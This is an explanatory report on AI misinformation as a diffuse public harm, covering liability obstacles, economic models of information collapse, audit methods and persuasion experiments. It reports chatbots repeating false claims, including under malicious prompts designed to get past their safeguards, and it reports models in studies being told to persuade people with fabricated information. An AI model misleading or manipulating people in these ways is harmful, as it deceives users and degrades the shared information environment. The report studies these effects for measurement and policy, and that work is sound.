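# Measuring and Assigning Responsibility for AI Misinformation That Harms the Public at Large

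## Why this kind of harm has no obvious victim to sue

AI misinformation is false or misleading information that an artificial intelligence system produces or helps to spread, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A chatbot that invents a court case produces misinformation, and so does a campaign worker who uses the chatbot to write fake news stories, though deliberate misinformation is usually called disinformation. Sometimes the falsehood injures a particular person. For example, someone whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a convicted fraudster can sue for defamation, and courts know how to handle such claims.

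Much of the damage from AI misinformation is to the information environment, the shared stock of news, reference works, search results and conversation from which people learn about the world. When that stock becomes less reliable, everyone who draws on it loses a little, including people who have never used a chatbot. This is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread over so many people that no one has a loss worth suing over. It is also what economists call an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its producer does not pay. Pollution is the textbook case. The economist Joseph Stiglitz compares misinformation to pollution in Ethosfera's interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*. He says that producers of misinformation escape the full consequences of what they do, while everyone else spends "enormous resources sorting out the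 good from the bad information".

Several parties stand between an AI model and the people it misleads. A developer trains and releases the model. A deployer builds it into a product, such as a health-advice app or a tool for writing web articles. A user asks the tool for an article and posts it, and a platform, such as a search engine or a social network, carries the article to readers. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Google develops models, builds them into its own products and runs the search engine that shows people the answers. The readers may have no dealings with any of these companies.

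### Fifty million people and 40 cents each

Suppose that unreliable AI output leads 50 million people to spend one extra minute each checking facts. At $24 an hour, each person loses 40 cents' worth of time, for a total of $20 million. Suppose the developer could have prevented all of it for $5 million. Doing so would have left society $15 million better off but the developer $5 million worse off, because the developer bears none of the $20 million loss. A lawsuit is one way to move such a cost back to whoever caused it, but a suit over this harm would face problems with standing, causation and damages.

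Standing is the right to bring a case. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Reverses Google Settlement But Ducks Ruling on Its Fairness* summarises the rule from *Spokeo v. Robins* that plaintiffs in US federal courts must allege concrete harm, not just a breach of a statute. Courts have accepted very small losses of money as injuries, so the size of the loss is not the main obstacle. But no one lost money here, and the developer would answer that careful readers check things anyway. A plaintiff who complained only that the information environment had got worse would have no stronger a case, because everyone else has the same grievance.

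To prove causation, the plaintiff must tie the lost minute to a defendant. Most readers cannot tell whether a model wrote an article, or which one. The developer can blame the deployer's design, the deployer can blame the user who posted without checking, and all of them can point out that people wrote plenty of unreliable text before chatbots existed. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) calls the reader's difficulty the knowledge gap problem. Smuha also finds a "many hands" problem among potential defendants at three levels: among the components of one system, among the people in one organisation, and across the network of organisations that use the technology.

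Even a plaintiff who won on every other issue would collect only 40 cents in damages, too little to justify suing. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. Smuha also describes an egocentrism problem, in which people accept a practice because they personally gain from it, as a reader who likes a chatbot may well do.

A class action pools many small claims into one case, but there may still be no practical way to pay each person, and the plaintiffs may still lack standing to sue. The closest real test was a privacy case, *Frank v. Gaos*, in which plaintiffs sued on behalf of about 129 million users of Google's search engine, alleging that the company had disclosed their search terms to other websites. According to Gibson Dunn's *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), the parties settled for $8.5 million, of which $2 million went to lawyers' fees and costs. The remaining $6.5 million comes to about five cents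 a person. Public Citizen's *Frank v. Gaos* reports that paying class members individually was infeasible, so the settlement sent the money to organisations that protect internet privacy. The Supreme Court never decided whether that was fair, because it was still unresolved whether the plaintiffs had standing.

### False beliefs, lost trust and missing facts

The lost minute is the time a careful reader spends to avoid being misled. The harms that the reader is trying to avoid are of three kinds, and an assessor who confuses them will count the wrong thing.

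Suppose a medicine is dangerous in pregnancy. A woman who reads that it is safe, and believes it, is harmed by a false belief. Another woman reads a true warning but dismisses it because she thinks anything might be fake these days. She is harmed by lost trust in true information, though she may never have seen a false statement about the drug. A third harm is a weaker incentive to produce reliable information. A newspaper would have investigated the medicine, but it lost the readers who paid for such work because a chatbot gives them the gist. The loss is the article it would have published, and this can occur without anyone making a false statement.

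These harms can move in opposite directions. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, point out that AI errors currently protect news producers, since people who cannot fully rely on a chatbot still visit the original source. A more accurate chatbot would cause fewer false beliefs but take more readers away from news producers. They also cite field evidence from Campante and colleagues that worry about AI-generated misinformation lowers trust in news overall but raises demand for the most trusted sources. So a falling error rate alone does not show that the information environment is improving.

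### How cheap answers can shrink the supply of facts

A US National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University, is the fullest economic account of the incentive problem. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that it extends an argument he made with Sanford Grossman in 1980. They argued that if market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for collecting it, and people would stop collecting it.

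In the model, producers such as newspapers and websites earn money from visits, and they choose how much truthful and untruthful material to make. Untruthful material is cheaper, costing a fraction θ of what truthful material costs. A share ω of consumers can spot lies at no cost and ignore them, while the rest cannot tell the difference. Information also goes stale, so the stock of truthful information, Q, lasts only as long as producers replenish it:

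change in Q = new truthful information − δQ

where δ is the rate at which old information loses its value.

AI makes information easier to process and pass on, which could raise or lower production. It also captures a share λ of the time people spend searching, which leaves producers with 1 − λ of the visits and always lowers production. With the formula and values that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their diagrams, raising λ from 20 to 40 percent shrinks the lasting stock of truthful information by about a fifth. Once λ passes roughly 50 percent, no positive stock can sustain itself, an outcome they call informational collapse.

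The other two effects concern lies. AI makes them cheaper, which lowers θ. It may also make them harder to spot, which lowers ω, although AI detection tools have the opposite effect. If both groups of consumers value new information equally, the condition for a market without lies reduces to ω + θ > 1. If 60 percent of people can spot a lie and a lie costs half as much as the truth, the sum is 1.1, and producers make only truthful material. If the cost of a lie falls to 35 percent of the cost of the truth, the sum drops to 0.95, and with the paper's illustrative settings, lies make up about 35 percent of new material. At 30 percent of the cost, they make up nearly 60 percent. None of these inputs comes from data, but they show how abruptly the share of lies can rise.

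AI companies and platforms benefit early by gaining attention, as does anyone who sells cheap content. Users also benefit at first because they get answers faster. Original producers lose from the start. Users may lose later as the stock of facts behind the answers shrinks, and so may the AI companies, whose models need fresh material. In *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) stress that this can happen without superintelligence, as long as AI can undercut human reporting before it can replace it.

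Nobody in the market corrects this harm. A newspaper cannot charge all the people who hear about its investigation second-hand, so it never earned the full value of the work even before AI. A single dominant AI company might hold back, since ruining its suppliers would hurt it later. Competing companies have less reason to, because whatever one of them leaves alone another can take. Fact-checking does not solve the problem either, because its benefits also go mostly to people who do not pay for it.

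Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* (2026) calls the model "economic proof" of what people already sense, which goes too far. The proof shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, some of which are strong. The model leaves out subscriptions and reputation, so an outlet caught lying suffers no later loss. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge both omissions and concede that they have no proper theory of welfare. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, objects that without calibration to real data, a reader cannot know how large the effects are or which matter most. Li also asks for a clearer account of when intermediaries take readers from publishers and when they bring in new ones, since news aggregators can do both.

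There is some evidence that the mechanism is real. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. The paper also reports that automated crawlers account for 65 percent of the most expensive traffic at Wikimedia, the foundation that pays for Wikipedia's servers. But Stack Overflow relies on volunteers, so its decline is only indirect evidence about newsrooms that depend on advertising.

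### Two reasons for the law to care

A cost without a plaintiff is not automatically a legal wrong. Two accounts try to explain why this one should be.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that the wrong lies in how the text is produced. They use the term "careless speech" for an answer to a factual question that an ordinary user would reasonably take as true but that has one or more defects. For example, it may invent facts, draw on a single school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty or misreport its sources. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson had been indicted. He never had been, but the chatbot gave a scandal as the reason and linked to a news story that also discussed Donald Trump, whose troubles it had confused with Johnson's.

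Wachter and colleagues worry more about errors that only an expert would notice than about large blunders, which are easy to catch. The reader suffers what they call the harm of being misinformed, and the public suffers a slower harm as people repeat the errors and developers train new models on them. Their example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words with Scots ones from a dictionary, and few people looked closely enough to notice. When Wachter and colleagues later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote accented English instead.

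Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on providers of language models, including general-purpose ones, to reduce careless speech. This duty could fit the 40-cent case, because a regulator could enforce it by examining the company's precautions, without finding an injured reader. The difficulty is that careless speech is a broad category. An accurate but incomplete answer can count as careless, and Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can justifiably disagree about particular outputs. Their examples also come from systems of 2023 and early 2024, so they are more useful for illustrating the concept than for measuring the current problem.

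Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interests are damaged. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person, and collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group. Societal harm goes beyond that sum because it damages an interest that society holds as a whole. When a biased facial recognition system misidentifies people of colour, each of them suffers individual harm and together they suffer collective harm. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

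In the worked example, the $20 million is a collective harm, the sum of 50 million small losses. If the same falsehoods also made it harder for voters to agree on basic facts before an election, that would be a societal harm, which adding up lost minutes would not measure.

Smuha looks for remedies in European environmental law, which does not require an injured individual. Public authorities must assess the environmental effects of major projects in advance and take public comments. A European agency monitors the state of the environment, and members of the public can demand information and challenge certain official decisions without proving a personal loss. Public nuisance law similarly lets officials sue over interference with a right common to everyone. Smuha wrote before ChatGPT existed, but the gap remains. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of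 Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund finds that EU rules still focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

### How far the pollution comparison goes

Misinformation is hard to treat as pollution because nobody agrees on what clean information would be. Wardle (2023) recalls in *Misunderstanding Misinformation* that most of the content people were calling fake news was genuine material used out of context. The same photograph can inform in one post and mislead in another. A respondent with a medical background, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Clean Up Our Information Environments*, observes that toxins are just as hard to define because everything depends on context. It is also hard to establish a baseline against which to measure an increase in misinformation. An article from the Oxford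 Internet Institute found little support for the popular claim that the Covid-19 pandemic brought a flood of misinformation markedly worse than what came before.

AI output also differs from smoke because it is harder to regulate separately from the useful product. A regulator can restrict a factory's smoke without restricting what it makes, but a chatbot delivers good and bad information through the same channel, sometimes in the same paragraph. Wachter and colleagues accept that a chatbot's answers will often be correct, and Noroozian and colleagues expect AI to help open knowledge projects with translation and cataloguing. A rule that made developers refuse every doubtful question would block many true answers along with false ones. Misinformation has no natural unit of measurement either. One tonne of sulphur dioxide is much like another, but a count of false statements would treat a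 wrong birthplace and a wrong drug dose as equal.

These objections count heavily against any scheme, such as a tax or court award, that needs a single measure of pollution in the information environment, but much less against the economic core of the comparison. Environmental regulators limited mercury without first defining a perfectly clean river, and a regulator could likewise start with errors that almost anyone can check, such as citations to documents that do not exist. The usefulness of chatbots does not settle whether to limit their harms, just as the usefulness of steel did not settle whether to limit smoke from steelworks. In the worked example, the developer could have prevented $20 million of harm by spending $5 million. That precaution was worth taking however much good the chatbot did, provided it did not also deprive users of useful answers worth more than $15 million.

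## Measuring unreliable AI output and people's exposure to it

The $20 million figure in the worked example was based on assuming that 50 million people each lost a minute. In a real case, an assessor would have to find out how often AI systems produce false output and how many people come across it. The assessor chooses a unit to count and a standard of truth, draws and grades a sample, and multiplies the error rate by the number of people reached.

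### From one answer to an error rate

Researchers can measure unreliable output per claim, answer, page or view, and the choice can change the result several times over. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. About one in nine factual claims in the summaries had no support in the sources cited. If each claim carried that risk independently, a summary with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 45 percent of the time. The same product could therefore have a rate of 11 percent when measured by claim or 45 percent when measured by summary. Neither figure is a rate of falsehood, because few of the unsupported claims were fabrications.

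The natural unit for measuring unreliable output is the answer for a chatbot, since people receive whole answers, and the page for web text. Counting views comes closest to measuring harm, but data on views is the hardest to obtain.

The simplest standard of truth is a list of claims that fact-checkers have already disproved. It leaves little room for argument, but it covers only falsehoods prominent enough to have been checked. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, use a broader standard, counting a "significant issue" wherever an answer contains something that "could materially mislead the user". This includes bad sourcing and missing context but leaves more to the grader's judgement. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context,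 so the narrower standard would miss a good deal. Either standard needs a date, since the best available evidence about a news event can change within hours.

Ideally, an audit would test a random sample of the questions people really ask. Outside auditors cannot see those questions, so they write their own, usually on subjects where they expect errors. Suppose an assistant answers 30 million factual questions a day. Of these, 28 million are routine, and it gets 3 percent of them wrong. The other 2 million concern breaking news, and it gets 33 percent of those wrong. Altogether it gives 1.5 million false answers a day, or 5 percent of the total. An auditor who tested only breaking news would find an error rate of 33 percent. Applying that rate to all 30 million answers would give an estimate of 9.9 million false answers a day, more than six times the true number.

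Grading is difficult because many answers are partly right. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR's graders checked three things in each response: whether the opening was accurate or challenged the false premise, whether the body accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and whether the response reached the correct conclusion. They classed a response that met all three criteria as a "debunk", one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled".

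Two people should grade each answer separately, and the assessor should report how much their agreement exceeds chance. If each grader passed 90 percent of answers at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time.

### From an error rate to harmful answers

Most of the 1.5 million false answers in the example will do no harm. The table follows them through the remaining steps, using invented percentages.

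| Step | Share that remains | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a factual answer | | 30,000,000 |
| The answer contains a significant falsehood | 5 percent | 1,500,000 |
| The user reads the false part | 80 percent | 1,200,000 |
| The user believes it | 50 percent | 600,000 |
| The user acts on it in a way that does harm | 2 percent | 12,000 |

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Suppose the assessor knows only that the error rate is between 3 and 8 percent, that users read the false part 60 to 90 percent of the time and believe it 30 to 70 percent of the time, and that 0.5 to 5 percent of believers act harmfully. The result could then be anywhere from about 800 to about 76,000 a day. Audits narrow only the error rate. The last two steps need evidence about belief and behaviour, and audits provide little of it. For example, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for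 most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This suggests that most users do not check an answer against its sources, but it does not show how many believe the answer.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. People may be most inclined to believe a chatbot on subjects they know least about, and those may be the subjects it gets wrong most often. It is safer to multiply separately for each kind of question, such as medicines, elections or sport, and then add the results.

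The calculation also counts only harm from false beliefs. It leaves out the 600,000 people who read a falsehood and reject it, though some of them will have spent a minute checking it, as in the earlier example. An assessor who wants to include that time has to count it at the third step.

### What audits of AI answers have found

The largest audit of news answers is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy errors such as invented details or outdated information.

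That article's headline overstates the findings, because an answer with a missing or misleading citation may contain no false statement. The 20 percent figure is a better starting point for counting false answers. Gemini also raised the 45 percent figure considerably, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

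Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC test, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although developers had replaced many of the models by then. An assessor could use the study to show that AI assistants misrepresented news across languages in mid-2025, but would need new tests to show how common the problem is now.

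NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tests chatbots much more often but on far fewer subjects. For its August 2025 audit, it wrote three prompts about each of 10 false claims, according to Euronews (2025): a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated false information 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year before, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28 percent across 11 chatbots. The company repeated the exercise with 10 false claims in May, but its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate.

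These audits are useful for finding weaknesses, but multiplying their rates by the number of questions people ask would not give a reliable estimate of exposure. Every prompt concerned a falsehood already in circulation, and in the August 2025 round a third of the prompts simulated a bad actor. The samples are also small. With 30 prompts for each chatbot, a rate of 35 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because each claim is tested with three prompts. The drop from 35 to 28 percent might mean only that the second set of claims was easier to spot as false.

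### Why an error rate can rise while answers improve

The apparent doubling in NewsGuard's figures is partly due to chatbots no longer declining to answer. They declined 31 percent of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, according to NewsGuard's account in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If all the remaining responses either repeated or corrected the falsehood, corrections rose from 51 to 65 percent of all responses. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the failure rate rose from 26 to 35 percent, which is a real deterioration but well short of a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that chatbots had also gained web access, which made them more accurate on some prompts but exposed them to more false material.

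Whether the change was an improvement depends on what people do when a chatbot declines to answer. A refusal leaves them better off if they then read a reliable newspaper, but may not if they give up or turn to a worse source.

Refusals also make the "hallucination rate" from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis easy to misread. The firm's AA-Omniscience test asks models difficult factual questions, and the rate is how often a model guesses among the questions that it fails to answer correctly. That is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. To get the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, an assessor also needs the model's accuracy:

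wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to 6 percent of all questions. A second model that answers 40 percent correctly and guesses wrong on 12 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to 7.2 percent. The second model has a far lower hallucination rate (12 percent against 60) but misinforms people more often. The gap widens if we exclude questions on which the models admit ignorance. About 6 percent of the first model's answers are then wrong, compared with 15 percent of the second's.

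The hallucination rate cannot be used by itself to calculate exposure, but it is still useful because it measures how a model responds to questions it cannot answer correctly. Its developer can change that behavior by training the model to respond that it doesn't know.

### AI text that nobody reads

Audits of chatbots miss the AI text that people post on websites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured that text in 5.1 million pages, spanning January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public web archive. It estimates that by August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text written or edited by AI. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

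Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, and Visokay and colleagues took unusual care to correct for them. The basic correction is simple. If a detector flags a share f of pages, catches a share s of the AI pages, and wrongly flags a share a of the human ones, then

true share = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 6 percent of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 1 percent. If it flags 30 percent, the true share is about 29 percent. False alarms distort the result most when AI text is rare. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate using pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed. They also let the error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text.

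Their 24 percent describes all the pages in the archive at one time, old and new, and newer pages contain more AI text. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a study of English-language sites from the Internet Archive, in which about 35 percent of newly published websites were partly or wholly AI-made by mid-2025. Neither figure is a rate of misinformation, because both include harmless uses, such as a shop owner having a chatbot tidy up the opening hours.

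These figures also don't measure what people read. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites in six tiers of centrality, based on how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites, which include Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least central, such as those of small businesses and clubs. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but the pattern suggests that AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of the web as a whole.

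Music is a clearer case because one company can count both supply and use. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. These are a large share of uploads but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, so many did not come from real listeners. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as few as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

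The comparison is a little unfair because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of old favourites. New songs by humans may also go largely unheard. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which accounts for part of the gap. This suggests that a platform can limit exposure to AI content without stopping its supply.

An unread page can still mislead people indirectly. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A propaganda site with no human visitors could therefore reach the public through a chatbot that searches the web, and an assessor who counted only the site's visitors would miss this exposure.

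Surveys measure exposure more directly, but coarsely. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20 percent of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the previous week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports on a survey by the British regulator Ofcom. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 10 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television. The surveys ask about different things, and none records how many AI answers each respondent sees, so someone who uses a chatbot for news once a week counts the same as someone who uses it 20 times a day.

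### Sorting false content by the harm it could do

A count of false answers also gives every error the same weight. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, showed chatbots a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT as a 2024 fire in a Tel Aviv apartment building. It is easier to imagine someone acting on Grok's error than on ChatGPT's.

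Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, tried to make that kind of distinction systematically. They took 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had made or might have made. Graders then asked, in turn, whether the content creates a substantially false understanding, whether acting on it would have important consequences, whether enough people believe it for those consequences to follow, and whether those people have the means and motive to act.

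More than four in five of the 112 items were substantially false, but only 46 passed every test. Of the other 66, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, such as a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody when he really was in custody. Another 19 were false but unimportant, such as an image of a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires. Too few people believed another 24, and the people who believed the last six had no means or motive to do harm.

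Audience size was a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and most of those had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage drew 1.8 million views, but commenters overwhelmingly recognised it as fake. A fake announcement that a Conservative MP was defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Some harms, such as a swing in an election, occur only if thousands of people act on a falsehood, while others need only one person to do so.

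The share that passed, 41 percent, should not be used in the last line of the exposure calculation. The sample is not random, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 cases, and only two of the 112 items were chatbot text. The grades are also forecasts. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) presents the model as an early warning system, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that further research would be needed to establish whether any of the harms took place.

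Different graders might also give different grades. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports that two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied a 2024 trial of the model and concluded that applying it consistently across people and organisations "poses a challenge". For the UK study, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues added a "gold standard" review to check that the evidence supported each finding. Reviewing finished grades can catch mistakes, but it does not measure how often two people working separately would agree, and the team reports no figure for that. A court or regulator should ask for one before relying on such grades.

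### Accuracy compared with what?

Even an accurate count of false answers would overstate the harm if it ignored what people would have read otherwise. Suppose that users of the assistant in the example would have used a search engine instead, and that it would have misled them 4 percent of the time. The assistant's 5 percent error rate then adds 300,000 false answers a day rather than 1.5 million. If the later steps in the example stay the same, the number of harmful cases falls from 12,000 to 2,400. If the search engine would have misled them 6 percent of the time, the assistant has left people better informed than the search engine would have.

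Few audits compare AI answers with ordinary search results, but NPR and NewsGuard did so in July 2026. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time on average, and they left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results, but they varied by product. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

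This is good evidence against assuming that every AI error adds to the total amount of error in the world, but weak evidence about everyday use. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal searches, which is a fair point about any test built from propaganda. The two kinds of product are also hard to compare. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, but a person who searches reads one or two links and may pick a bad one. The test therefore compared what the products showed, which may differ from what people would take away from either.

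The right baseline also depends on what the assessor wants to know. To estimate AI's total effect on the information environment, an assessor would compare it with the sources it replaced. To decide whether a developer was careless, it makes more sense to compare the product with a safer version the developer could have released. Even a chatbot that is more accurate than a search engine might cause $20 million in harm through errors that the developer could have prevented by spending $5 million.

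Developers and the companies that run the products hold most of the missing data. They know which questions people ask, in which languages and how often, and which version of a model answered. They can see whether a user followed a link, asked again or reported a mistake. Search companies know when their AI summaries appear, but NPR found that they disclose little about it. In the test, Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. Social networks restrict researchers' access to audience data, so Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues believe that their own view counts are too low.

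Another weakness of outside audits is that companies can fix the failures they hear about. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This may help users who ask those questions, but anyone who repeats the test will find an improvement that may not extend to other questions.

The EBU and BBC want developers to publish accuracy results regularly for each language and market, and a law could require them to. Only the company that holds an assistant's logs can draw a random sample of its real answers, but the work need not be expensive. If 5 percent of the answers are false, independent graders could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 2,000, with users' names and private details removed.

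## Estimating effects on belief, trust and behaviour

Counting false answers and the people who read them measures exposure. To measure the harm it did, an assessor must estimate what people would have believed and done if the AI output had not existed.

AI-generated political ads can reach many voters even when the use of AI has little effect on them. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) follows such ads in US campaigns. At $50 per thousand views, the price campaign professionals quoted for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), $80 million would buy 1.6 billion views. But without AI, most campaigns would probably have filmed ordinary ads and bought the same airtime. The effect of AI is then the difference between how the AI ads affected voters and how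 ordinary ads would have affected them, which could be close to zero. If AI instead allowed a campaign to fake a speech by its opponent that nobody could have staged otherwise, the whole effect of the fake counts as an effect of AI.

Researchers can't observe the same voter both with and without seeing an ad, so they compare groups. They can randomly choose which survey participants see the content, which gives the cleanest evidence about beliefs, or run an experiment inside a real service and record what its users do afterwards. To estimate effects across a whole country, they usually have to multiply the effect measured in a survey by the number of times people saw the content.

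### What a chatbot can do to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest random-exposure study of chatbots. Its 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Those in the treatment group then each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Because assignment was random, the difference in final opinions between the treatment and control groups measures the effect of the conversation.

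A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Opinions about candidates may be harder to move. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a US experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

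Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims by the models and rated 81 percent of them accurate. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts or apparent facts. Models told to provide information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. The instruction to provide information lowered the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

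The falsehoods themselves do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, a large version of Meta's Llama, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they accounted for the total number of claims. Such a small rise in inaccuracy is a weak test, so falsehoods could still matter more than the Llama result suggests. Most likely, the models persuaded people by making many claims, and more of what they said was wrong when they said more.

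An assessor therefore cannot treat the 11.8 points as damage done by misinformation. The right comparison is a version of the same conversation with the false claims corrected, which might have moved opinion nearly as far. People would still leave the original conversation with false beliefs, but a scale of political agreement does not measure those.

The effect would also shrink outside a survey, where nobody pays people to concentrate. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. A 5-point effect in a survey could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 3 points in real life.

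### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

A field experiment needs no such discount, because it records what people do in their ordinary lives. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes one run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1 percent of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a picture quiz. Most of the 17,199 people who took it were subscribers.

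About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which ones AI had made, getting 28 percent of the answers right. The rest saw real pictures and tried to say which countries they came from, getting 88 percent right. The researchers then surveyed both groups and, for about 6,000 people, linked their survey answers to records of visits and subscriptions. In July 2026, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) presented further results in slides with the same title.

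| Effect of the AI quiz | 2025 paper | July 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.3 standard deviations | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news | Down 0.1 standard deviations | Down 0.05 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper | Up 2.5 percent in the immediate aftermath | Up 2.5 percent over three days, about 1.5 percent over 14 |
| Subscriber retention after five months | Up 1.1 percent | Up 1.1 percentage points |

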